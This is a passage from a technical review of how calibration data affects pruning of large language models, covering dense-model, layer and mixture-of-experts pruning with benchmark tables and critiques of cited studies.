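| CommonsenseQA | 17.7 | 42.5 | 51.0 | 37.1 |

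All three arithmetic datasets beat C4 overall, and SVAMP also beat the Pile. SVAMP's lead over the Pile was larger on the older LLaMA-7B, at 2.2 points. Calibrating on a task's own dataset did not reliably preserve performance on that task. On Llama 2-Chat, only CommonsenseQA gave the best score on its own test, and only five of the nine datasets beat the Pile on theirs.

Calibrating on e-SNLI or CommonsenseQA instead of the Pile lowered the model's arithmetic scores by more than 5 points, but calibrating on arithmetic text did not lower its language scores by a comparable amount. One possible reason is that arithmetic word problems combine ordinary English with numbers, so they may activate units that both kinds of task need.

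However, these tests can reveal little damage because the dense model already scores low on several of them: 5.8% on GSM8K, 51% on WinoGrande (50% by guessing), and about 40% on the two ANLI tests (33% by guessing). None of the nine tasks measures recall of facts without answer options. Such recall is part of the general ability that fell when Xu and colleagues calibrated on maths at 60% sparsity.

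The form of the calibration text could matter more than its subject. When Bandari and colleagues calibrated on single GSM8K questions without answers and padded the rest of each sequence, the nine-task average was 20.5%. It was 38.0% when they filled each sequence with questions and answers.

Adding worked reasoning to those answers raised the average on the three arithmetic tests by about 1 point but lowered the average on the other six by 2 points. The loss is better established than the gain, because the model solved 6 more of SVAMP's 300 problems but got 55 fewer right out of 1,200 on the later version of ANLI.

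Some kinds of text are unsuitable for calibration. Random letters and digits gave an average of 27.8%, and rows of dots gave 22.4%.

### Differences between ordinary texts

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) compared five sources of general text: C4, RedPajama, Wikipedia, news articles and RefinedWeb, another filtered collection of web pages. It pruned nine models to the 2:4 pattern, using ten samples from each source. With Wanda, LLaMA-7B's average over ten zero-shot tests ranged only from 52.2% to 52.7%, depending on the source. With SparseGPT, it ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%.

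Scores on individual tests could vary much more between samples from a single source. With SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B's BoolQ score ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across ten samples of C4. If an experiment uses only one sample per source, an apparent difference between sources can therefore be due to chance. All five sources cover many subjects, so these results are weak evidence about calibrating on a single task.

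Structured pruning can be more sensitive to the choice of calibration data. When An and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B with FLAP, the pruned model averaged 50.37% on seven commonsense tests with C4 as calibration data and 48.33% with WikiText2. They describe the difference as insignificant, but the pruned model keeps 53% of the unpruned model's margin over guessing with C4 and 46% with WikiText2.

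More than half of the gap comes from HellaSwag, where the scores are 52.1% and 43.7%. HellaSwag's everyday scenes probably resemble web pages more than encyclopaedia articles. BoolQ and OpenBookQA scores are slightly higher with WikiText2, so the average understates how much the choice of text matters.

Text that looks better to a person isn't necessarily better for calibration. Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *NIRVANA*, introduce a structured method that scores heads and neurons by how much they affect the model's output. They compared three samples from BookCorpus:

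| Calibration sample | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|
| A disjointed list of fantasy characters and their titles | 105 |
| A coherent passage about the Crusades | 223 |
| Rambling, absurd fiction | 534 |

Three samples are too few to establish which features of a text help, and all three results are poor compared with the perplexity of 8.5 for the dense Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main model. But the fivefold range shows that a structured method can be very sensitive to its calibration text, even when all the text comes from one corpus. The method normally uses only 32 extracts of 128 tokens, about 4,000 tokens in total, so chance differences between samples may be large.

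Ai and colleagues therefore prune the model once with each candidate calibration sample and keep the sample whose pruned model's predictions are closest to the dense model's on held-out text. With half of Llama-3.1-8B removed, this selection lowered WikiText perplexity from 72.3 to 48.9.

### Why the text sometimes matters little

A low pruning ratio helps because units that matter very little to one kind of text also tend to matter little to others. The correlation of 0.62 that Liu and colleagues found between neuron rankings on WikiText2 and PTB gives a rough idea of the effect. If the scores on both corpora were jointly normal with that correlation, then

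average score of removed neurons on PTB ≈ 0.62 × their average score on WikiText2

where each score is in standard deviations from the mean. If a method removes the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons on WikiText2, their average score on PTB is about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. If it removes half the neurons, the average is only 0.5 below. As the cut gets deeper, the method deletes more neurons that are important for the other text.

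Bandari and colleagues found the expected trend with Wanda, with the gap between the best and worst of four broad corpora growing from 2.0 points at 50% sparsity to 5.5 at 70%. But most of the larger gap came from the sentence-inference tests, where even the best pruned model scored below chance.

Pruning at a low ratio can still damage an ability that depends on units the calibration text rarely activates. At a 20% ratio, GISP calibrated on web text cut a reasoning model's GSM8K score by two-thirds.

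Local scores such as Wanda's can also reduce the influence of the text, because part of the score is the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the data. Taking logarithms separates the two parts:

log(score) = log |W_ij| + log ‖X_j‖

Suppose the two terms are independent and have equal variance, and the second term has a correlation of 0.5 between two texts. The scores then have a correlation of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, so the rankings agree better than the activations do.

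This protection is probably weaker in structured pruning. Individual weights vary widely in size, but a structured score combines all the weights in a column. If the weights were independent draws from one normal distribution, the norms of columns with 4,096 weights would vary by only about 1%, and the activations would almost entirely determine the ranking. Real columns differ by more than that, but Wanda's stability in unstructured pruning is still a poor guide to structured methods. This may be why Wanda-sp, though a local method, gained so much from task data on GSM8K.

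### Removing layers only while a task improves

The strongest challenge to the idea that narrow data does harm comes from TALE, a depth-pruning method that Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, designed to improve a model's accuracy on a chosen task. It works as follows:

1. Remove each layer in turn and measure the model's accuracy on validation questions from the task.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy.
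3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a set threshold, then choose among the models found along the way.

The method prunes without retraining or a target size. Across five models and nine benchmarks, it produced smaller models that matched or beat the dense ones. In one case, deleting one layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the harder GSM8K problems from 39% to 59%.

Some of these gains may come from following the answer format better. When the dense Llama-3.1-8B generated its answers, it scored only 53.8% on WinoGrande, close to guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues measured 73.6% for the similar Llama-3-8B. But format can't explain all the gains, since Naim and colleagues also report an increase on ARC-Easy, from 76% to 79%, when they score the options by probability.

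*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines when such cuts help. The team first trained a 12-layer model from scratch on a simple task. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers x and y from a straight line, y = ax + b, and the model had to predict y for a new x. During training, a and b were always between −1 and 1.

On new lines from the same range, TALE found no layer worth removing. When a and b could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, removing two layers slightly lowered the mean squared error on these unfamiliar lines, from 0.0405 to 0.0344, but raised the error on the original range nearly 1,500-fold, from 0.000008 to 0.0118.

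Cuts chosen for ranges up to 2 or 3 also lowered the error by 7–18% on wider ranges, from 4 to 10. However, the full model performs poorly at the widest range. With a and b between −10 and 10, its error is 33.8, compared with about 44 for always answering zero.

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either maths or code and ran TALE separately for each test. In the table, "none" means that no cut helped.

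| Fine-tuned on | Test that guided the cut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH-500 | 87.5 | None |
| Maths | MMLU mathematics | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| Maths | BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| Code | Code Alpaca | 55.0 | None |
| Code | MMLU mathematics | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| Code | MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Code | MMLU college computer science | 53.0 | 61.0 |

Each gain was measured on the same test used to choose which layers to remove, so these results don't measure transfer. To test transfer, Sharma and colleagues took the maths-tuned model whose layers had been removed using MMLU's high-school mathematics questions and tested it on high-school computer science. Its score rose from 66% to 68%.

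### A geometric explanation

Sharma and colleagues explain these gains by the geometry of the model's internal representations. They describe the pattern in each layer by the lengths of the vectors, the distances between tokens' vectors, and how the vectors vary together. Unfamiliar inputs depart from the pattern characteristic of familiar ones, and some layers enlarge the difference. A layer that refines a familiar representation can therefore push an unfamiliar one further from what later layers were trained to handle.

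In the maths-tuned Llama, the last token's vector was further from earlier tokens' vectors on MMLU questions than on MATH-500 problems, and this difference appeared after layer 14. Removing five layers chosen for MMLU mathematics reduced this difference.

In another small regression model, they measured the difference in covariance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

M = Σ_familiar^(−1/2) × Σ_unfamiliar × Σ_familiar^(−1/2)

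S = (1/d) × sum over j of |log μ_j|

Here each Σ is a covariance matrix, the μ_j are the eigenvalues of M, and d is the number of dimensions. S is zero when the two covariances are identical. Removing the first layer lowered S at the end of the network from 0.64 to 0.52 and cut the error on unfamiliar inputs by 43%. When each of the 12 layers was removed separately, nine removals lowered the error, and only those nine reduced the covariance difference.

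The evidence that geometry causes the improvement is weaker. In one test, Sharma and colleagues gradually reduced the correction that one layer adds in the maths-tuned Llama. Accuracy on MMLU mathematics rose from 36.7% with the full correction to 38.9% with none. This shows that the layer's correction lowered accuracy on those questions, but it doesn't show why.

Another test kept a layer but added a matrix after it that approximately reversed its effect. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when the layer was removed. Reversing a layer's effect is almost the same as removing the layer, so the similar results don't show that geometry was responsible. Reversing the effects of all five selected layers gained only 3.1 points, compared with 7.4 from removing them.

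Another detail counts against the explanation. The paper's clearest example of a layer that amplifies unfamiliar inputs is layer 3, which typically makes vectors about eight times longer on MMLU's religion questions. TALE didn't remove that layer, though admittedly it was choosing layers for mathematics.

The paper also gives conflicting results for a test meant to rule out the simpler explanation that pruning just shrinks representations. Pruning increased the distances in that test according to the main text, but reduced them according to a figure caption.

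### How much the gains show about pruning

TALE does not have to reach a target size, which is the hardest part of ordinary pruning. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, it stops as soon as no further deletion improves accuracy. For MMLU mathematics, it removes five layers, which contain only about 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters.

Hinostroza and colleagues used a similar search but removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, and the pruned models lost 30% of their margin over guessing on other tasks. The results are compatible, because a few layers can hurt performance on a particular test even if removing more of them destroys useful abilities.

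"Unfamiliar" also has a narrow meaning here. Llama-3.1-8B was first trained on a huge range of text, so MMLU mathematics is unfamiliar only relative to the later fine-tuning on worked maths solutions. The boundary isn't clear even in the paper, which treats MMLU mathematics as familiar in one description of a larger maths-tuned model but as unfamiliar in the results table.

Fine-tuning may have caused the problem that pruning fixed. Before pruning, the maths-tuned model scored 36.7% on MMLU mathematics, below the code-tuned model's 43.0%. Training on maths probably did not make the model worse at maths in general, but it could have made it worse at choosing a lettered answer. Removing five layers raised the maths-tuned model's score to 44.1%, about the same as the unpruned code-tuned model's.

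The tests are also small. MMLU's high-school mathematics test has 270 questions, so the rise from 36.7% to 44.1% means 20 more correct answers. Even with its small development sets, the subject has only about 300 questions, and Naim and colleagues found that TALE needs 500 to make a stable choice of layers. If the same questions were used to choose which layers to cut and to measure the result, the gain is probably an overestimate.

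High-school computer science has 100 test questions, so the transfer gain is two questions. The standard error of a score near 67% is almost 5 points, so the result is not evidence of a real improvement and doesn't rule out a modest loss.

### When narrow data is safe

Narrow calibration data is safest when the model will only do the task the data represents. Even then, a broad corpus is worth trying too, because calibrating on a dataset beat calibrating on the Pile on that dataset's own test for five of the nine datasets in the Bandari experiment.

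If a model has to stay general, narrow calibration data is a reasonable choice only when the cut is small and pruning can stop as soon as other abilities begin to suffer. That requires separate tests of abilities the calibration text doesn't cover, such as factual recall and long calculations. These tests are needed even if the target task improves, because the cut that raised the maths-tuned Llama's MMLU mathematics score also lowered its MATH-500 score. There is no good evidence that narrow data is safe for all these abilities when structured pruning has a fixed target of 20% or more.

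## Does removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model follow the same pattern?

Most of the results so far come from models that use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their weights for each token. If different weights serve different subjects, pruning such a model for one subject could largely preserve its performance there but ruin its performance on other subjects.

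### How the layer works

In most or all layers of such a model, many small experts replace the single large feed-forward block. A small matrix called the router, with one row per expert, gives every expert a score for each token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, which is known as top-k selection, and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ over the k selected experts of g_i(x) × f_i(x)

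Here f_i(x) is the output of expert i for the token x. The gate g_i(x) is a weight calculated from the router's scores, and in many models the k gates add up to 1.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 per token. Newer models have more experts, each of them smaller. Qwen3-30B has 128 per layer, and DeepSeek-R1 has 256.

An expert is a natural unit to delete because it shares no neurons with the other experts and its output is the same length as theirs. Deleting it removes its matrices and its row of the router. Experts also contain most of the parameters, about 45 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion according to *Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Removing two of the eight experts in each layer cut Mixtral's size by 24%, enough to fit it on one 80-gigabyte processor instead of two. The saving is mainly in memory, because each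 layer still runs two experts for every token.

### Where the tokens go after a deletion

When one of a token's selected experts is removed, the router replaces it with the expert that has the next-highest score. Suppose four experts have router scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 for a token, and the layer uses two. The router selects experts 1 and 2, with gates of 0.73 and 0.27. After expert 1 is deleted, it selects experts 2 and 3, with gates of 0.62 and 0.38. The deletion therefore replaces expert 1's output with expert 3's and more than doubles expert 2's gate. The layer processes tokens that would not have been routed to expert 1 exactly as before.

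Some routers calculate each gate as a share of all the experts, so the selected gates add up to less than 1. In the example, experts 2 and 3 would then have gates of 0.21 and 0.13. Pruning software often recalculates the shares among the surviving experts, which raises these gates to 0.51 and 0.31. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four models with half their experts removed. Keeping the router's training scale was better every time, by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average over nine tasks. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to deleting experts may therefore come from recalculating the gates.

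### Choosing which experts to delete

Lu and colleagues choose experts by searching for the subset that best reproduces each layer's output on calibration text:

minimise ‖F′(x, C) − F(x)‖, where C contains r of the layer's n experts

F is the original layer, and F′ is the same layer with only the experts in C. Keeping six of Mixtral's eight experts means testing only 28 subsets per layer. For a layer with 128 experts, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep half, so larger models need a faster method.

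REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced, scores each expert separately:

score of expert j = average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖ over the calibration tokens that select expert j

REAP bases its score on a bound. If changes to the other gates are ignored, replacing expert j with expert i changes the layer's output by at most g_j × (‖f_j‖ + ‖f_i‖). The replacement varies from token to token, so REAP uses only expert j's term, g_j × ‖f_j‖.

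Averaging an expert's contribution over only the tokens that select it protects experts that are rarely selected but contribute a lot when they are. Suppose 10,000 tokens select expert A, which contributes 0.2 to each, and 50 tokens select expert B, which contributes 1.5 to each. The totals are 2,000 for A and 75 for B, so a method based on totals would delete B, while REAP would delete A because its average is lower. But B's average comes from only 50 tokens, and B might get much larger gate values on text from its specialty, so the choice of calibration data still matters.

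Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AIMER*, avoid calibration data altogether. Their score depends only on an expert's N weights, written as one long list w:

score = ‖w‖₁ / (√N × ‖w‖₂)

‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 when all the weights are equal in magnitude and lower when a few dominate. AIMER deletes the experts with the highest scores. The justification is empirical, based on the remaining experts' tendency to produce less similar outputs.

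### Web text, code and mixtures

Liu and colleagues also ran REAP with different calibration data on Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B and on Qwen3-30B, using about 4.2 million tokens each time and no retraining. The code data contains programming instructions with responses. The writing score comes from WildBench, where another model judges responses to real users' requests. The multiple-choice score averages eight tests, including MMLU, and guessing would score about 34% overall.

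| Test | Calibration data | ERNIE, 25% of experts removed | ERNIE, 50% | Qwen3, 25% | Qwen3, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Unpruned model | 55.7 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| | C4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 58.9 | 4.6 |
| | 1 part code, 3 parts C4 | 50.1 | 30.1 | 60.2 | 54.7 |
| | Half code, half C4 | 52.0 | 43.4 | 62.5 | 54.5 |
| | Code | 53.4 | 45.7 | 61.7 | 59.0 |
| | None (AIMER) | 45.5 | 16.3 | 59.5 | 36.1 |
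| Writing | Unpruned model | 47.9 | 47.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| | C4 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 56.8 | 22.6 |
| | 1 part code, 3 parts C4 | 42.6 | 23.6 | 60.7 | 30.1 |
| | Half code, half C4 | 41.0 | 21.8 | 59.1 | 32.9 |
| | Code | 35.2 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 28.5 |
| | None (AIMER) | 40.2 | 21.7 | 60.4 | 41.3 |
| Multiple choice | Unpruned model | 72.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| | C4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| | 1 part code, 3 parts C4 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 74.0 | 67.0 |
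| | Half code, half C4 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 66.6 |
| | Code | 66.5 | 57.7 | 70.6 | 59.6 |
| | None (AIMER) | 68.1 | 59.8 | 72.3 | 63.8 |

Switching from C4 to code raises the coding score by more than 40 points in three of the four cases and lowers the multiple-choice score by only 1.5 to 3.2 points. Pure C4 is a poor choice even for general abilities, since the mixture with one part code beats both pure C4 and pure code on writing and multiple choice in all four cases. This may be because the code data includes instructions and responses, which are rare on web pages.

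No mixture of data is best at every task. Using only code gives the best coding score in three cases, while AIMER, which uses no data, gives by far the best writing score when half of Qwen3's experts are removed.

Pruning with C4 as calibration data doesn't always damage abilities that C4 represents poorly. Removing half of Qwen3's experts this way, using REAP, lowers its average on two maths tests only from 86.2% to 84.9%. The same procedure cuts ERNIE's average from 80.4% to 37.3%.

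Multiple-choice tests can miss a complete loss of coding ability. Liu and colleagues also removed a quarter of Qwen3's experts with a method that sums the sizes of each expert's outputs on C4. The multiple-choice average fell by 0.1 points and GSM8K by 1.6, but the model scored zero on every coding test. This suggests that the method deleted a few experts that the model needs to write code at all. Lasby and colleagues found the same pattern and report that most of their models calibrated on C4 failed to write coherent programs.

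Lasby and colleagues found a larger loss from calibrating on narrow data. They removed half the experts from an earlier version of Qwen3-30B. When they calibrated on code, the model kept 97% of its coding score but only 42% of its margin over guessing on the same eight multiple-choice tests. When they calibrated on C4, it kept 39% of its coding score and 63% of that margin.

### Large models pruned for one domain

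Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) most directly tested how pruning for one domain affects others, in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. For each domain, they gave 25 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and used the questions and its responses as calibration data. Their method, EASY-EP, multiplies an expert's gate value by the size of its output, as REAP does, but gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot. The expert's score is the sum over all tokens.

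The table shows scores after EASY-EP removed half the experts without retraining the model. Bold marks the domain that supplied the calibration data. AgentBench-OS tests whether a model can operate a computer through typed commands, USMLE is a medical exam, and FinanceIQ is a Chinese finance exam.

| Calibration data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | AgentBench-OS | USMLE | FinanceIQ |
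|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Maths | **79.2** | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Coding | 38.0 | **61.1** | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | **70.1** | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| All tested domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 | 58.0 |
| General web pages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | – | – | – |

Each specialised model is nearly as good as the original in its own domain, but losses in other domains range from moderate to almost total. The science model keeps about 84% of the original's scores on both AIME and LiveCodeBench. The coding model keeps half of the AIME score and about a third of the margin over guessing on GPQA-Diamond, while the maths and science models lose almost all ability to operate a computer.

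General web pages are the worst calibration data in the table. A model pruned with them solves no AIME problems, whereas one pruned with coding data solves 38%. The coding data contains R1's reasoning, so pruning with it probably keeps experts that the model needs for any long chain of reasoning. The form of the text also matters within a domain. When Dong and colleagues replaced the maths questions and responses with pretraining-style maths text, the AIME score fell from 79.2% to 29.3%.

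Other experiments confirm that using data from a task's domain to choose which experts to remove helps preserve performance in that domain. When Lu and colleagues removed two of Mixtral's eight experts, its GSM8K score fell from 58.6% to 41.0% if they used C4 to choose them, but only to 51.3% if they used competition maths problems. *OMP-MoE* (2026) used maths data to remove half of Qwen3-30B's experts, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 89.1% to 89.8%. With code data, its HumanEval score fell only from 93.3% to 89.6%.

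Even a very large model can perform much worse on tasks outside its target after experts are removed. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, using calibration data that included function calls and records of software agents. Its coding average fell only from 63.1% to 62.4%, but its MMLU score fell from 87.2% to 63.6%, leaving 62% of its original margin over guessing. Its score for multi-turn tool use fell by more than half, from 35.5% to 16.4%, although the calibration data contained tool use.

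### A model that seems to improve

In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much less damage from pruning. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using Lu and colleagues' reconstruction objective and no retraining. They found that about half the experts can be removed before scores fall below those of the unpruned model, and that removing a quarter can improve scores. Using more than a small number of calibration samples did not consistently help.

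They also compared a set of competition problems called MATH, C4, and a private Chinese corpus covering 26 subject areas:

| Calibration data | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| MATH | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Private corpus | 40.5 | 61.1 |

As expected, maths data gives the best maths results and C4 gives the best MMLU results. The MMLU difference is reliable because the test has about 14,000 questions. MathQA has only about 3,000, so the 1.9-point gap between MATH and C4 could be chance.

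The unpruned scores are much harder to trust. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of about 85% for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, almost 30 points above the 56.3% in this comparison. Most likely, Salim and colleagues' test setup didn't let the model reason before answering, or presented the questions in an unfamiliar format. Pruning may then have raised the scores by changing how the model handles the format. A model could lose much of its knowledge or reasoning ability and still beat such a low baseline, so the claim that half the experts can be removed should be tested in a setup where the unpruned model performs normally.

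### Specialised or redundant?

Experts are not interchangeable, though on some tests removing them at random does little more harm than choosing them carefully. On eight multiple-choice tests, Mixtral averages 67.6% unpruned, 63.0% with two experts per layer removed at random, and 64.2% with two removed by Lu and colleagues' search. The choice matters far more on GSM8K, where removing four per layer at random leaves 0.7% and searching with maths data leaves 37.1%. Random removal also does severe harm to models with many small experts. When Dong and colleagues randomly removed half of R1's experts, its average over eight benchmarks fell from 67.2% to 17.4%.

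The choice of experts also changes with the subject. Lu and colleagues' search kept the same six experts for C4 and maths in only 4 of Mixtral's 32 layers. Random choice would match in about one layer, so the overlap is small, although sets that differ by a single expert also count as different. Ali and colleagues found that changing the domain of the calibration text altered the set of deleted experts 4 to 9 times as much as drawing a new sample of general text. Within maths, Dong and colleagues found that the 128 most important of R1's 256 experts overlapped by more than 84% between different competitions, compared with the 50% expected for random halves.

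Dong and colleagues also tested specialisation causally by deleting only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain and not for the others. Deleting the maths experts lowered the AIME score by 9.8 points and GPQA by 1.7, while deleting the science experts lowered GPQA by 11.8 points and raised AIME by 2.3. This is stronger evidence of specialisation than we have for single neurons in pruned models. The losses are still modest, so the model must rely heavily on experts that several domains share.

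Training methods may affect how far experts specialise. A router can send most tokens to a few experts, so developers often add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. Salim and colleagues argue that this pushes tokens towards less suitable experts and makes the experts redundant, but they don't measure the effect. It should depend on whether the loss balances use across a large batch of mixed text or within each document. Balancing across a batch still allows one expert to specialise in code and another in law, whereas balancing within each document means the law expert has to process code as well.

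DeepSeek-R1 fits this argument. Its developers balanced the load mainly by adjusting the router's scores instead of adding a strong penalty, and its experts are clearly specialised. But R1 also has far more experts than Mixtral, which could explain the difference. Pruning otherwise identical models trained with and without the penalty would show whether the penalty is responsible.

### Is narrow calibration more dangerous here?

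Narrow calibration seems to do less harm in mixture-of-experts models than in conventional ones when the same share of parameters is removed. After REAP used code data to remove a quarter of the experts, ERNIE kept 85% of its margin over guessing on multiple-choice tests and Qwen3 kept 92%. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers for one benchmark, the model kept an average of 70% on the others. The comparison is rough, because a large set of programming tasks is broader than one benchmark, and removing experts leaves attention and the number of layers unchanged.

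The risk grows when 50% of the experts are removed, a common target because specialised models still do well on their own tasks at that level. The multiple-choice margin falls to between 42% and 64% with code data, and some abilities, such as operating a computer, nearly disappear.

Calibrating on broad web text is also a less reliable safeguard than it is in conventional models. An expert that serves code or long reasoning may receive few tokens from web pages, and deleting it removes millions of related weights at once. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise traces poor chart reading after pruning to calibration data made up mostly of natural photographs. A more varied mixture raised the score on a chart test by 13.9 points, with almost no loss on the other tests.

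## How can generality be kept during pruning or restored afterwards?

The easiest way to protect a model's generality is to change the calibration text, since the pruning method can stay the same. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration text works better the more closely it resembles the dense model's training data. Developers of open models rarely publish that data, so Ji and colleagues used the model to generate a substitute by continuing short pieces of real text, then discarded the continuations with the highest perplexity. With unstructured methods such as Wanda, this improved performance by up to 2.7%.

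### Why a model's own text can replace its training data

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the training text, which has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the training text + D_KL(training text ‖ model)

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text, and is zero only when they match. Training makes this divergence small, so text sampled from the model statistically resembles the training data and should activate similar units. This fits Compresso's finding that self-generated text preserved MMLU scores better than C4 did, although the self-generated set was also larger.

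Text generated by the model is an imperfect substitute for its pretraining data. An instruction-tuned model no longer writes like the data it was pretrained on. Small samples also usually miss rare subjects, whether they come from the model or from the real data. If a subject makes up one in 10,000 training documents, a set of 128 samples will miss it about 99% of the time.

### Reasoning traces

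Reasoning models learn partly from their own solutions, through reinforcement learning, so neither web pages nor human-written answers look much like the text they produce. The team behind GISP, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, use this in a structured method called RESP:

1. Take 500 questions from a task's training set and let the dense model write solutions of up to 2,048 tokens.
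2. Score each head and neuron by gradient times weight, counting only the loss on tokens the model wrote.
3. Prune to the next milestone, such as 20%, let the pruned model answer the same questions again, and repeat with the new solutions.

Scoring a model on its own text has an odd mathematical consequence. If the model samples from its exact probabilities, the average gradient is zero:

average of ∇ log p(text) = Σ p(text) × ∇ log p(text) = ∇ Σ p(text) = ∇ 1 = 0

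A score that averaged signed gradients would tend towards zero for every unit as the number of samples grew. RESP avoids this by taking absolute values before averaging over solutions.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, for Qwen3-8B. The dense model scores 96.7% and 87.6%.

| Pruning ratio | Wanda | GISP | RESP, dense model's solutions only | RESP, regenerated solutions |
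|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.9 / 51.4 | 90.5 / 73.0 | 95.5 / 84.0 | 95.5 / 83.7 |
| 30% | 16.4 / 11.2 | 79.7 / 27.1 | 92.7 / 80.3 | 91.4 / 81.5 |
| 40% | 3.6 / 5.7 | 14.4 / 12.6 | 65.1 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 59.6 |

Regenerating the solutions makes little difference at pruning ratios up to 30% but a large difference at 40%. At that ratio, the pruned model writes differently from the dense model, so the old solutions no longer represent the text it has to handle. MathQA questions have five options, so scores below 20% probably mean the model often failed to give a usable answer.

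These gains are large for structured pruning without retraining, but they provide little evidence about generality because Wang and colleagues tested only GSM8K and MathQA, the two tasks the questions came from.

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) do test transfer in *Think Before You Prune*, a separate paper with the same main title, but with unstructured pruning. They used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of two DeepSeek reasoning models, calibrating on C4, human-written solutions to maths problems, or the model's own solutions to the same problems. The calibration set in the last row includes only medium-length solutions to problems the model got right at most 75% of the time. Of the five tests, only GPQA-Diamond, which covers science, is outside maths.

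| Calibration text | Qwen-7B, five tests | Qwen-7B, GPQA | Llama-8B, five tests | Llama-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 65.2 | 40.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 |
| C4 | 50.9 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 14.1 |
| Human-written maths solutions | 55.9 | 24.4 | 43.8 | 9.5 |
| The model's own solutions | 60.1 | 34.8 | 48.2 | 17.3 |
| Selected own solutions | 62.0 | 38.8 | 49.6 | 18.2 |

With human-written maths solutions, the Qwen model scores 25% on science, the level expected from guessing, while with its own maths solutions it keeps much of its ability. The problems are the same, so the difference comes from how the solutions are written. When Xiang and colleagues removed the thinking from the model's solutions, leaving only the final write-up, the five-test average fell to 55.7%, no better than with human solutions. Solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, also worked less well than the model's own,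 with a GPQA score 10 points lower. Whether the solutions were correct made little difference, as wrong ones averaged 40.6% on the three hardest tests and right ones 41.3%.

The Llama results limit how far this finding generalises. Every pruned Llama model scores below chance on GPQA, so better calibration text did not preserve their science ability. The selection step adds only 1.4 to 1.9 points to the averages in the table and requires 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens at every problem.

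### Grouping neurons by function

Another approach keeps ordinary calibration text but changes how neurons compete with one another. FANG, the method that Yu, An and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, introduced, is meant to stop neurons for common contexts from crowding out those for rarer ones. In each layer it works as follows:

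1. Sort the calibration tokens into seven clusters of similar contexts.
2. Measure how much each neuron affects the loss on each cluster, and assign the neurons to seven groups of equal size.
3. Put neurons that rank highly for many clusters into an eighth, shared group, and never prune it.
4. Prune each of the seven groups separately, giving more weight to tokens from contexts like its own.

FANG also removes fewer units from layers that change their input a lot. It takes up to an hour on LLaMA2-7B and can be added to methods such as FLAP or ZipLM (which Yu and colleagues call OBC). Adding it to ZipLM at a 30% pruning ratio raises LLaMA2-7B's average on seven commonsense tests from 57.9% to 59.8%. The gain is larger for Llama-3.1-8B at 20%, from 56.9% to 64.5%. On MMLU, LLaMA2-13B's score rises from 38.1% to 42.4% at a 30% ratio, but LLaMA2-7B's stays near chance, at 26.3%.

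Little of the gain comes from grouping by function. Adding the components one at a time to LLaMA2-7B gives these results:

| Components | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|
| ZipLM alone | 57.88 | 52.47 |
| + different ratios for different layers | 59.17 | 53.90 |
| + protected shared neurons | 59.64 | 54.38 |
| + separate pruning of functional groups | 59.83 | 54.96 |

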